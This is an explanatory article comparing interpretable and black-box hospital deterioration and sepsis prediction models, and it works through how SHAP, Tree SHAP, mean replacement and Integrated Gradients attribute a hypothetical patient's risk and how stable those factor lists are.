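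Three smaller comparisons used public research databases. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) and *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) predicted in-hospital death among intensive care patients, and *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) predicted readmission.

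| Study | Readable, or closer to it (AUROC) | Black box (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Edelson and colleagues, deterioration | NEWS2 0.831; NEWS 0.829 | eCARTv5 0.895; Rothman Index 0.828; Epic Deterioration Index 0.808 |
| Churpek and colleagues, deterioration | Logistic regression (eCARTv2) 0.775; NEWS 0.766 | eCARTv5 0.834 |
| *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, death | Logistic regression 0.823 | Boosted trees 0.855 |
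| Hegselmann and colleagues, death | Additive model with 714 inputs 0.872; with 34 inputs 0.850 | Neural network 0.870 |
| *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, readmission | Logistic regression 0.675 | Boosted trees 0.696 |

These figures can be compared only within a row. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829 in Edelson and colleagues' study and 0.766 in another, partly because Edelson's team sampled one observation per stay, which tends to raise the AUROC.

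For readmission, the boosted trees had a small advantage, identifying 64% of readmissions against 60% for logistic regression at almost the same PPV. The intensive care dataset in the third row included only 191 deaths, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap widely. Logistic regression did slightly better there on a second measure, which gives more weight to finding rare events.

The gap on the wards is much larger. At thresholds matched for sensitivity, eCARTv5 had a PPV of 17.3% against 9.5% for NEWS. Over the study, eCARTv5 would have triggered an alert for 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS while missing 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations.

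This does not show that the advantage came from boosted trees. Edelson and colleagues credit the model's form, but also its dozens of extra inputs, especially trends, which neither NEWS nor NEWS2 uses. Neither study fitted an additive model to eCARTv5's 97 inputs, a comparison Rudin's weaker rule would have required, so we can't tell from them how much of the advantage a readable model could have kept.

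A more complex model isn't necessarily more accurate. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reported that NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, did better than the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary score whose structure Epic has not published. Edelson and colleagues note that the index appeared to beat NEWS in studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt, which defined deterioration differently. Yale staff could also see the Epic scores during the study period, so their responses might have prevented some of the events the index predicted.

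Readable scores have had some success in intensive care. Zhu, Rudin and colleagues report that GroupFasterRisk's scores predicted death about as well as APACHE IV, an established score, with at most a third as many parameters, and performed similarly to black-box models. The scores also predicted death better than two older scores among patients who already had sepsis, but that is a different task from predicting who will develop it.

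### When a readable model is hard to read

An additive model can have too many inputs to be readable. Hegselmann and colleagues' model matched the neural network only when it had 714 inputs, and no committee could review the resulting 714 curves and more than 254,000 possible pairs. They cut it to 34 inputs and 34 pairs so that doctors could examine it, and the AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.850. A logistic regression on all 714 inputs had about the same AUROC as the smaller model, but its 714 weights are hardly readable either.

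Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because a model can divide the credit between them in several ways and predict equally well. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) states that there is then no unique additive explanation, even for a model that only adds its inputs together. In Hegselmann and colleagues' model, for example, the Glasgow Coma Scale had one curve for the total score and others for its components, so a reader had to interpret them all together.

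The same problem arises when the nurse crosses out Mrs Hale's antibiotic. The model learned its lactate and breathing curves together with the antibiotic term, which may reflect some of the risk from infection. If the model had been trained without that term, lactate and breathing would probably have contributed more, so 14% may be too low. GroupFasterRisk exposes this ambiguity by producing many scores of similar accuracy for experts to choose from. A hospital can then avoid a suspect variable, but the score it chooses is only one of several that fit the data equally well.

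### Whether doctors can read the curves

Hegselmann and colleagues also tested whether doctors could understand an additive model. They recruited 12 doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of a German university hospital. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined eight graphs, four showing single inputs and four showing pairs of inputs. Half of the graphs agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. The doctors read off values, judged yes-or-no statements about each graph, and said whether they would keep the graph in the model.

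The doctors read values correctly 91% of the time and judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Specialists got 89% of the statements right and residents 78%. The doctors usually said they were certain they understood the graphs, but Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors could overestimate their ability. Common complaints were jagged curves, faint heat maps and odd behaviour at extreme values.

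The doctors hardly agreed on which graphs to keep. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.01. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards, with some keeping any graph they could treat with caution and others keeping only those that matched what they knew. Twelve doctors from one department are a small sample, but their disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants clinicians to repair a model by removing bad terms. Removing a term is technically easy. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes setting a term to zero in a pneumonia model that had learned a misleading effect of asthma. A hospital still has to decide who chooses which terms to remove and by what rule.

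Hegselmann and colleagues argue that a transparent model can spare busy staff from checking each prediction, because experts can check the model once. That check can catch mistakes that recur across patients, such as an implausible curve, but not the problem with Mrs Hale's antibiotic. Patients on antibiotics do have sepsis more often on average, so reviewers could reasonably approve a curve showing this. Mrs Hale's nurse would still need to notice that the average does not apply to her. The study did not ask doctors to judge predictions for individual patients, so it can't show whether they would notice such exceptions.

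### Which model suits which situation

NEWS2 suits a ward nurse deciding whether to call a doctor about a patient who is getting worse for any reason. The nurse already has all the inputs, can check the sum, and can give colleagues a number they know. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* cites a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other early warning scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. Edelson and colleagues recommend the original NEWS as a standard comparator for newer tools. A hospital has little reason to buy a secret score that performs worse than NEWS on the hospital's own patients.

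A learned sparse score makes more sense when the outcome is specific, such as death in intensive care, and the hospital has enough past cases to fit one. Its developers should involve clinicians in choosing among equally accurate versions and prefer inputs that staff record reliably. If laboratory values or trends matter and a few dozen inputs are enough, an additive model may be better. It needs people with time to review the curves before launch, and a display that lets a nurse find the antibiotic's contribution quickly. Showing only the top three terms would lose much of the model's advantage, since the terms that lower the risk might never appear.

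A black-box model is worth considering when it remains clearly more accurate than a readable model built from the same inputs, and when the extra accuracy would noticeably reduce false alerts. At the lower threshold in Edelson and colleagues' study, NEWS would have triggered an alert for about 101,000 patients who did not deteriorate, compared with about 60,000 for eCARTv5. To make up the difference themselves, clinicians using NEWS would have to dismiss about four in ten of its false alerts while dismissing no more true alerts than eCARTv5 misses.

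## Computing feature attributions for one patient

A black-box model outputs only a score, so a hospital that chooses one needs a second calculation to produce the factor list. Developers use several such calculations, and they can rank the same patient's inputs differently. An invented model with two yes-or-no inputs is small enough to check by hand. L is 1 if the patient's lactate is high, T is 1 if the heart rate is fast, and both are otherwise 0:

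log-odds of sepsis = −4 + 1.0L + 0.8T + 0.6LT

The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.6 only when both signs are present. Mrs Hale has both, with a lactate of 2.6 and a pulse of 104.

| Signs present | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| High lactate only | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Fast heart rate only | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| Both (Mrs Hale) | −1.6 | 16.8% |

Her log-odds are 2.4 higher than those of a patient with neither sign. Lactate alone accounts for 1.0 of that and heart rate alone for 0.8. The remaining 0.6 comes from the two signs occurring together, so any attribution method needs a rule for dividing it between them.

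### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, which was how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. His solution lets the players join one at a time, records how much the payoff rises as each one joins, and averages the results over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The share of input i is

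φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

- M is the number of inputs.
- S is a set of inputs that does not contain i. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set.
- v(S) is the model's output when we reveal only the inputs in S.
- The second bracket is therefore the change in output when we reveal i after the inputs in S.
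- The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the inputs before i, (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and M! orders in total.

With two inputs there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half. If we reveal Mrs Hale's lactate first, the log-odds rise from −4 to −3, so lactate gets 1.0 and heart rate gets the remaining 1.4. If we reveal her heart rate first, it gets 0.8 and lactate gets 1.6. The averages are 1.3 for lactate and 1.1 for heart rate, which add up to the full rise of 2.4. Each input gets its own term plus half of the interaction.

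Splitting the interaction equally seems to match how people share credit in simple cases. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, asked 33 people recruited online to divide a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. In one scenario, fever and cough added 2 points each, and having both added another 6. Shapley values agreed with the participants' consensus in all 12 scenarios. The participants were not clinicians, and no scenario had more than three symptoms.

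### What it means to leave an input out

The formula needs the model's output when some inputs are hidden, but most models cannot run on an incomplete record. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output, conditional on the revealed values. A common alternative fills the gaps with values from reference patients, whether or not those values fit the revealed ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which vital signs and blood results rarely are. Researchers call both versions SHAP, so a factor list labelled "SHAP" could come from either.

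The other difficulty is the number of sets, which doubles with each extra input. The 66 inputs in version 2 of the Epic sepsis model would give about 74 billion billion sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids this by running the model on a sample of partly hidden records and fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It works for any kind of model, but its results are estimates.

### Tree SHAP

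Lundberg and colleagues found a way to calculate the values exactly for models made of decision trees. We can draw the small model as a tree that splits first on lactate and then on heart rate, and suppose that the developers trained it on 100 patients. Three of the 10 patients with high lactate had a fast heart rate, as did 27 of the 90 with normal lactate.

At each split, the calculation follows Mrs Hale's own branch if we have revealed the input used there. Otherwise, it averages both branches, weighted by the share of training patients who went each way. With only her heart rate revealed, for example, the output is 0.9 × (−3.2) + 0.1 × (−1.6) = −3.04.

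| Inputs revealed | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | −3.64 |
| Lactate | −2.58 |
| Heart rate | −3.04 |
| Both | −1.60 |

Lactate adds 1.06 if it comes first and 1.44 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.25. Heart rate adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.98 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.79. These values are lower than the earlier 1.3 and 1.1 because the comparison is now with the average of the 100 patients, some of whom had one or both signs.

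Repeating this for every set of inputs would be far too slow in a large model. Tree SHAP is faster because it processes all the sets together as it moves down the tree. At each branch, it records the proportion of sets of each size that would reach that branch, because the Shapley weight depends on a set's size. At each leaf, it credits only the inputs on the path to that leaf. A boosted-tree score is the sum of its trees' outputs, so an input's attributions can be added across trees.

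Tree SHAP's running time grows in proportion to the number of trees, times the leaves per tree, times the square of the depth. For a model with 1,000 trees, 64 leaves per tree, a depth of 6 and 66 inputs, that is about 2.3 million steps, compared with roughly 3 × 10²⁶ for calculating the values directly over every subset of inputs. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing precise values by sampling for a kidney disease dataset with 333 inputs would have taken almost two days of processor time. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later made the running time proportional to the depth instead of its square. Explanations can therefore be computed fast enough to accompany a score that changes every 15 minutes.

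Older software credited inputs only in the order in which the tree split on them. In the example, that gives lactate 1.06 and heart rate 0.98. If the tree had split on heart rate first, lactate would have received 1.44 and heart rate 0.60, although both trees produce the same score for every patient. Averaging over all the orders removes this dependence on the order of the splits.

Sepsis researchers now use SHAP on very different kinds of model. *BOBM* applied it to a deep-learning model, and *Construction and validation of a sepsis prediction model* used it to rank three inputs in a random forest, which is also built from many trees. Developers also use SHAP where no clinician will see the result, and they can take months to examine it, unlike a nurse answering an alert. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, researchers in Edinburgh computed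 SHAP values for a complex model of falls risk, fitted to the records of about 196,000 patients, and used the patterns to decide which inputs and interactions to include in a conventional statistical model. The conventional model's C-index, a measure similar to the AUROC for outcomes that happen over time, rose from 0.805 to 0.815, compared with 0.820 for the complex model.

### Replacing one value with the population mean

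Mean replacement is much simpler. The software swaps one of the patient's values for the population mean, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. It then restores the value and moves on to the next input, so a model with 66 inputs needs only 67 runs. The sepsis system at Johns Hopkins ranked inputs this way and marked the top ones with a star, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

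In the small model, the easiest approach is to replace each sign with its absence. Removing Mrs Hale's high lactate lowers the log-odds from −1.6 to −3.2, a change of 1.6. Removing the fast heart rate instead lowers them to −3.0, a change of 1.4. The two changes add up to 3.0, but removing both signs lowers the log-odds by only 2.4, because both changes include the 0.6 interaction. On the risk scale, which Johns Hopkins used, the changes are 12.9 and 12.1 percentage points. Their sum, 25 points, is more than her total risk of 16.8%.

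Double counting matters little if clinicians see only a star, because a star doesn't show amounts. The method fails more seriously when two inputs can substitute for each other. If a model raises the predicted risk by the same amount whether one or both of two signs are present, and Mrs Hale has both, removing either one would leave her score unchanged. Both signs would therefore rank last. Shapley values would split the credit between them.

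Ranking by the size of the change also leaves out its direction. Unless the display shows the direction, a star could mark a value that lowered the predicted risk.

Even so, clinicians might well want to know what the score would have been if this one result had been ordinary, and the calculation gives them that. Shapley values do not. Mrs Hale's lactate has a SHAP value of 1.3, but the log-odds would fall by 1.6 if her lactate had been ordinary.

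### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks that read a time series need a different method, because every measurement at every hour is a separate input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. It is quick to compute but can mislead when used alone, because the model's response may have levelled off. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* gives the example of a patient with a temperature of 102°F. A slightly higher or lower temperature might barely change the predicted risk, so the gradient would be close to zero, although the fever may be the main reason for the alert.

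Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a reference record, which its inventors call a baseline, and moving in a straight line to the patient's actual record. It adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x is the patient's record, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The integral is the average gradient for input i along the line between them, and the first bracket is the change in that input from baseline to patient. A line from 98°F to 102°F passes the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the risk may rise steeply, so temperature's attribution includes that rise. In practice, the software takes 20 to 300 steps along the line. The method does not suit decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and is flat everywhere else.

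For the small model, L and T are both 0.5 halfway along the line. No patient has these values, but they are valid inputs to the formula. The gradient for lactate is 1 + 0.6T, which rises from 1.0 to 1.6 along the line and averages 1.3. The gradient for heart rate averages 1.1. These averages equal the Shapley values, but only because the interaction is a simple product. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the methods differ. The output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because the second is never the smaller along the line, whereas the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

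Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts deterioration on the ward from 55 inputs over time. Their baseline was the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases. They then rescaled each patient's attributions to standard deviations. For example, the effect of one measurement of delivered oxygen was 4.5 standard deviations above the average for that patient's other measurements. Readers can use the rescaled values to compare measurements within one patient, but the values no longer add up to the difference in predicted risk between the patient and the baseline.

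### Choosing the reference

All three methods compare the patient with a reference, and the choice of reference can change how the features rank. The table shows Mrs Hale's Shapley values for the same small model, computed against four references. The calculations assume that the two signs occur independently within each group, and that yesterday her lactate was already high but her heart rate was normal.

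| Reference | Reference log-odds | High lactate | Fast heart rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with neither sign | −4.00 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| The hospital's average patient (10% have high lactate, 30% a fast heart rate) | −3.64 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 2.04 |
| Patients on her surgical ward (60% and 40%) | −2.94 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1.34 |
| Mrs Hale yesterday | −3.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Her risk is 16.8% in every row. Lactate ranks first when she is compared with the hospital average and second when she is compared with her own ward, where most patients have it. It drops off the list when she is compared with herself yesterday.

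*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that an attribution against a group is the average of many comparisons with single patients. Of every 100 patients in the hospital, 63 have neither high lactate nor a fast heart rate, and against them Mrs Hale's lactate has an attribution of 1.3. Another 27 have only a fast heart rate. Against them the attribution is 1.6, because they share her fast heart rate and lactate gets the whole interaction. The other 10 have high lactate, so against them the attribution is 0. The average over all 100 is 1.25. The "average patient" in a SHAP explanation therefore summarizes a group and may not match any patient in it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no possible case whose output equals the average output.

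Clinicians in the interviews kept asking for trends, and using the patient's own past as the reference comes closest to providing them. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* adapted Integrated Gradients to do this. Suppose a doctor last saw a patient at 1:30 pm, and the patient's temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm. The baseline keeps the first two readings and repeats 100.1 for the later ones, as if the temperature had not changed since the visit. The attributions then explain only the rise in risk since 1:30.

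The researchers tested this on 40 alerts about the risk of death in intensive care. An intensive care doctor and two medical students judged whether each listed result was evidence that the patient had got worse. On average, they accepted 57% of the top three results, compared with 24% of results picked at random. In one patient, whose risk had risen from 62% to 86%, the method picked out a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean pressure of 74. Neither value was alarming in itself, but the pressures had been 72 and 95 for hours. However, simpler statistics on how often each result precedes death scored 52%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The explanations also came from a different model than the alerts, so the results show that the lists were medically sensible but not that they explained the alerts.

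If the explanation compares a patient with the day before, it will list nothing for someone who was very ill yesterday and is equally ill today, and a new nurse might take the empty list for good news. The choice of comparison should depend on the decision the clinician has to make. A nurse who saw Mrs Hale this morning probably needs to know what has changed since then, while a doctor meeting her for the first time needs the comparison with other patients.

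### Why log-odds are not percentage points

SHAP values for a boosted-tree model are usually in log-odds, because the trees' outputs add up on that scale. How much a SHAP value of 1.3 for lactate raises the risk therefore depends on the patient's starting risk. Adding 1.3 to log-odds of −4 raises the risk from 1.8% to 6.3%, or 4.5 points. Adding it to log-odds of 0 raises the risk from 50% to 79%, or 29 points. It always multiplies the odds by about 3.7, but few people reason easily in odds at a bedside.

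Developers can compute Shapley values directly on the risk scale. For Mrs Hale, compared with a patient with neither sign, lactate then accounts for 7.9 percentage points and heart rate for 7.1, which together make up the 15-point rise from 1.8% to 16.8%. Converting 1.3 and 1.1 separately would not give these figures. Lundberg and colleagues state that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for such a transformation. They built a slower version of Tree SHAP for this purpose, which compares the patient with one reference patient at a time.

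The change of scale can also change the ranking of the inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) plots attributions on both scales for the same model, and the most important inputs appear in a different order.

The starting point also differs between log-odds and risk. The average log-odds in Mrs Hale's hospital are −3.64, which converts to a risk of 2.6%, but the average of the patients' actual risks is 3.0%. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about loan decisions, where the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. A display that shows the "usual" risk beside the factor list, as the Pittsburgh clinicians wanted, should use the average of the risks.

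### What the guarantees cover

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties:

1. Under local accuracy, the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output.
2. Under missingness, an input that is absent from the explanation gets no credit.
3. Under consistency, if developers change a model so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

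Integrated Gradients has a version of the first property, since its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's. Its inventors also claimed that it was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives new conditions that uniquely identify the method.

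The Shapley guarantees determine a unique set of attributions only after someone has decided what leaving an input out means. Merrick and Taly compared several methods said to have these guarantees and got clearly different attributions for the same input. One of their toy models recommends job applicants based only on whether they are male. Conditional SHAP gave half the credit to lifting ability, which the model ignores, because all the good lifters in the data were men.

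The guarantees also hold for wrong predictions. If Mrs Hale has no infection, her lactate and heart rate still account for exactly 2.4 of log-odds, and the arithmetic is the same. The exact sum is guaranteed only for the full set of inputs, not for a list of the top three.

The guarantees do not concern causes either. As with the preventive antibiotic, removing a listed factor could lower Mrs Hale's score without lowering her risk of sepsis. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which rarely hold. *BOBM* acknowledges that SHAP values reflect statistical associations, but adds that clinicians can therefore take both direct causes and proxies into account. That seems too hopeful, because a SHAP value does not distinguish a cause from a proxy, so clinicians have to use what they already know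 to tell them apart.

No theorem shows that the explanations are useful to readers either, since the proofs are only about functions. The researchers who rated the 40 intensive care alerts left it to future work to test whether such explanations help clinicians identify false alerts.

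## Checking whether the factor list is stable

The hospital's software could have produced several different factor lists for Mrs Hale, but her nurse sees only one. Lactate contributed 13 points to her score, breathing rate 9 and the antibiotic 8. Suppose her pulse came fourth with 7 points and the other unlisted inputs together subtracted 1, leaving an unlisted total of 6. A shift of a point or two would then put the pulse on the list in place of the antibiotic, and the nurse would no longer see the one factor that gave her a reason to doubt the alert.

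Before asking clinicians to act on a factor list, a hospital should know how much of it depends on chance or arbitrary choices in the calculation. The main causes of variation are correlated inputs, retraining, random sampling, missing values, the handling of time and the choice of explanation method. Even a stable list can mislead, since the antibiotic could appear every time because of the same confounding.

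### When two inputs carry the same information

Creatinine and urea are waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood, so both usually rise when kidney function falls. Suppose developers have standardised creatinine (C) and urea (U) to an average of 0 and, as an extreme case, that the two values are equal in every patient. The model's output is 2C, and it does not use U. A patient with C = U = 1.5 has an output of 3, and the average output is 0, so the attributions have to add up to 3.

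The attributions depend on how SHAP fills in the creatinine when we reveal only the urea. Marginal SHAP draws it from reference patients regardless of their urea, which ignores the correlation. Their average creatinine is 0, so the output stays at 0. Creatinine therefore adds 3 whether we reveal it first or second, and it gets the full attribution of 3. Conditional SHAP fills in the creatinine we would expect in a patient whose urea is 1.5, which is also 1.5, so the output is already 3. Whichever input we reveal first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an attribution of 1.5, even though the model does not use urea.

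Another training run could have produced the model C + U or 3C − U instead. Each patient's score would be the same, because C and U are always equal. Testing accuracy on real patients therefore couldn't distinguish these models, but their marginal SHAP values differ.

| Model | Marginal SHAP (creatinine, urea) | Conditional SHAP (creatinine, urea) |
|---|---|---|
| 2C | 3.0, 0.0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| C + U | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
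| 3C − U | 4.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

In the last row, marginal SHAP makes high urea look protective.

Marginal SHAP describes the model's formula, while conditional SHAP describes how much knowing each input helps predict the output, whether or not the formula includes that input. Marginal SHAP runs the model on records that no patient has, such as a creatinine of 1.5 with a urea of 0, and a boosted-tree model may behave oddly on them. Conditional SHAP requires estimating how every input depends on the others, which is difficult with dozens of inputs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the treatment of hidden inputs a modelling decision and not merely a matter of numerical approximation in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.

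The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP can matter clinically because urea and creatinine sometimes diverge. Urea can rise out of proportion to creatinine in dehydration or gut bleeding, so a doctor who saw urea on the list might look for those problems, even though the model never used it. Marginal SHAP is the better fit for Mrs Hale's nurse, who wants to know whether the antibiotic order raised the score. Conditional SHAP could list the antibiotic even if the developers had left it out of the model.

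### Retraining the model

Near-copies cause similar trouble when developers retrain a model. A tree-building algorithm splits on whichever input separates the patients slightly better, and when two inputs are similar, which one it uses can depend on the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, calls the ranking of two such inputs "literally a coin flip" because retraining with a different seed reverses their order half the time. It also reports that the most important input by SHAP changed in 68% of 77 public datasets, though these were not specifically hospital records.

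*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) trained many models on random resamples of the same patients and combined them, which made individual predictions more stable. But the models' SHAP rankings varied widely. In data from the Framingham heart study, one model ranked systolic and diastolic blood pressure as the two most important inputs, while some others ranked them at the bottom.

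Some studies have found more stable factor lists. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* varied the training data and held out whole intensive care units. For the most consistent model, the top-ten input lists had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. Brown and colleagues found that two kinds of boosted-tree model for hospital admission ranked inputs similarly.

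However, these rankings are averages over groups of patients, and averaging cancels out much of the variation between individual lists. Lactate could rank second across a hospital every time the model is retrained, yet appear on Mrs Hale's list only some of those times.

### Random sampling in the explanation

The list can change even if the model stays the same, because Kernel SHAP and similar methods use random samples. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP five times on the same trained models and the same cases, drawing a new set of 100 reference records each time. For one loan application, the prediction was the same in the first two runs, but the first listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the second listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

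The researchers' data covered credit, income and diabetes, not hospital stays. They used randomly perturbed rankings to set a threshold for too much change. For one type of neural network on the diabetes data, the top three inputs changed by more than this threshold in 30% of comparisons between runs. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the figure was 49%, and the top input differed in 43% of comparisons. On the diabetes data, the top input kept first place in about 96% of runs, so most of the changes there were lower down the list.

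A standard measure of the distance between two sets of attributions barely reflected these changes. When several inputs have similar attributions, small changes in those values can reorder the inputs. A developer who checks only the values could therefore conclude that an explanation is stable even though the list on the clinician's screen changes.

One common way to reduce the noise is to replace the reference records with a few cluster averages. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the runs agree more closely with one another, but it also changed what the attributions were measured against. In 78% to 90% of comparisons on the borrower data, the top three inputs differed from those computed with the full set of reference records by more than the reference level.

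Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but some very confident predictions also had unstable rankings, and on the borrower data these were sometimes less stable than the rankings for uncertain predictions. A nurse therefore can't assume the factors beside a high score are dependable. Hospitals with boosted-tree models can avoid this source of variation by using Tree SHAP in the form described earlier, which has no random step.

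### Values nobody measured

Suppose nobody had measured Mrs Hale's lactate since her operation. The software might fill the gap with the hospital's median of 1.3, and lactate would probably drop off her factor list. It might carry forward a value of 3.1 from the operating theatre, which could put lactate at the top. Or it might leave the value missing, and the model's trees would send her down the branches they use for patients without a result. Each rule could give a different score and a different list, and the first two could display a current lactate when no laboratory had reported one since the operation.

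*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) compared SHAP values from complete data with those from the same data with gaps. In most experiments, the SHAP values changed most when XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, handled the gaps itself. The changes grew as more data went missing. In one set of results, the average squared error in the SHAP values rose from 0.005 with 20% of the data missing to 0.041 with 80% missing. The best method for handling gaps also varied between datasets, so a hospital has to test its method on its own records.

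The risk is small for some models. In Brown and colleagues' data, fewer than 5% of values were missing for any vital sign, because nurses measure vital signs for nearly everyone at triage. Blood test results on a ward are missing much more often.

### Turning a time series into one line

When a model reads a patient's record over time, each input can have a separate attribution for each hour. Twenty-four hours of 55 inputs give 1,320 attributions, but a factor list has room for about three. The software therefore needs a rule for reducing each input's hourly attributions to one number, and the choice of rule can change which input ranks first. The table gives invented attributions for three of Mrs Hale's inputs.

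| Input | 6 hours ago | 4 hours ago | 2 hours ago | Now | Net sum | Sum ignoring signs | Largest single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Lactate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pulse | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Ranking by net sum puts pulse first and breathing rate last, and ranking by largest single value swaps them. If the software counted only the last two readings, the net sums would be 0.7 for breathing rate, 0.4 for lactate and 0.3 for pulse. Only with the net sum over the whole period are the attributions guaranteed to add up to the difference between the patient and the reference. But that sum doesn't show that breathing rate went from lowering her risk to raising it, which is the most interesting result in the table and one that the clinicians who asked for trends would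 want to see.

The attributions can also change quickly. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applied 14 interpretability methods to a neural network that predicts circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. The data contain 231 inputs every five minutes for a week, or 465,696 values per patient, and the network makes a new prediction at every step. The paper compared attributions at neighbouring steps, five minutes apart, for two selected patients in circulatory failure.

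The patients' condition should hardly have changed in that time, but the attributions from most of the methods changed considerably. The gradient and SHAP methods also attributed most of the prediction to the current step and almost none to earlier ones, so they revealed little about how the failure had developed. Yadav and Subbian see no clear way to combine such attribution maps, whether by averaging or with a rolling window.

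They favour methods that learn which parts of the record to keep, with a penalty for abrupt changes over time. This penalty makes explanations smoother by design, so smoothness alone does not show that they describe the network better. Two patients are also too few to estimate how often the problem occurs.

### Different methods, different lists

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) measured disagreement between explanations for individual patients. The models predicted deterioration on the wards of a Brisbane hospital and readmission to a children's hospital. The study compared SHAP for boosted trees, SHAP for a neural network, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

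All the methods agreed on the top factor for 84% of the deterioration patients. They agreed on the top two, in any order, for only 20%, and on the top three for less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top factor for 55% of patients and on the top two for less than 1%.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement between explanation methods, because the comparison mixed two kinds of model and required every method to agree. Methods that pick different but related vital signs can also lead a clinician to the same conclusion. The paper reports slightly lower agreement, 82%, when it counts versions of the same vital sign as one factor. This merging should not lower agreement, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

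The team also checked whether the top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm. The two matched for 48% of patients with SHAP on boosted trees, and for 69% and 73% with the two methods on the neural network. Match rates rose to between 75% and 80% when the team excluded patients whose top factor was administrative, such as length of stay. But a mismatch doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. If the model relied on length of stay, an explanation that ranks it first describes the model correctly, even though it gives the nurse little information about what is going wrong with the patient.

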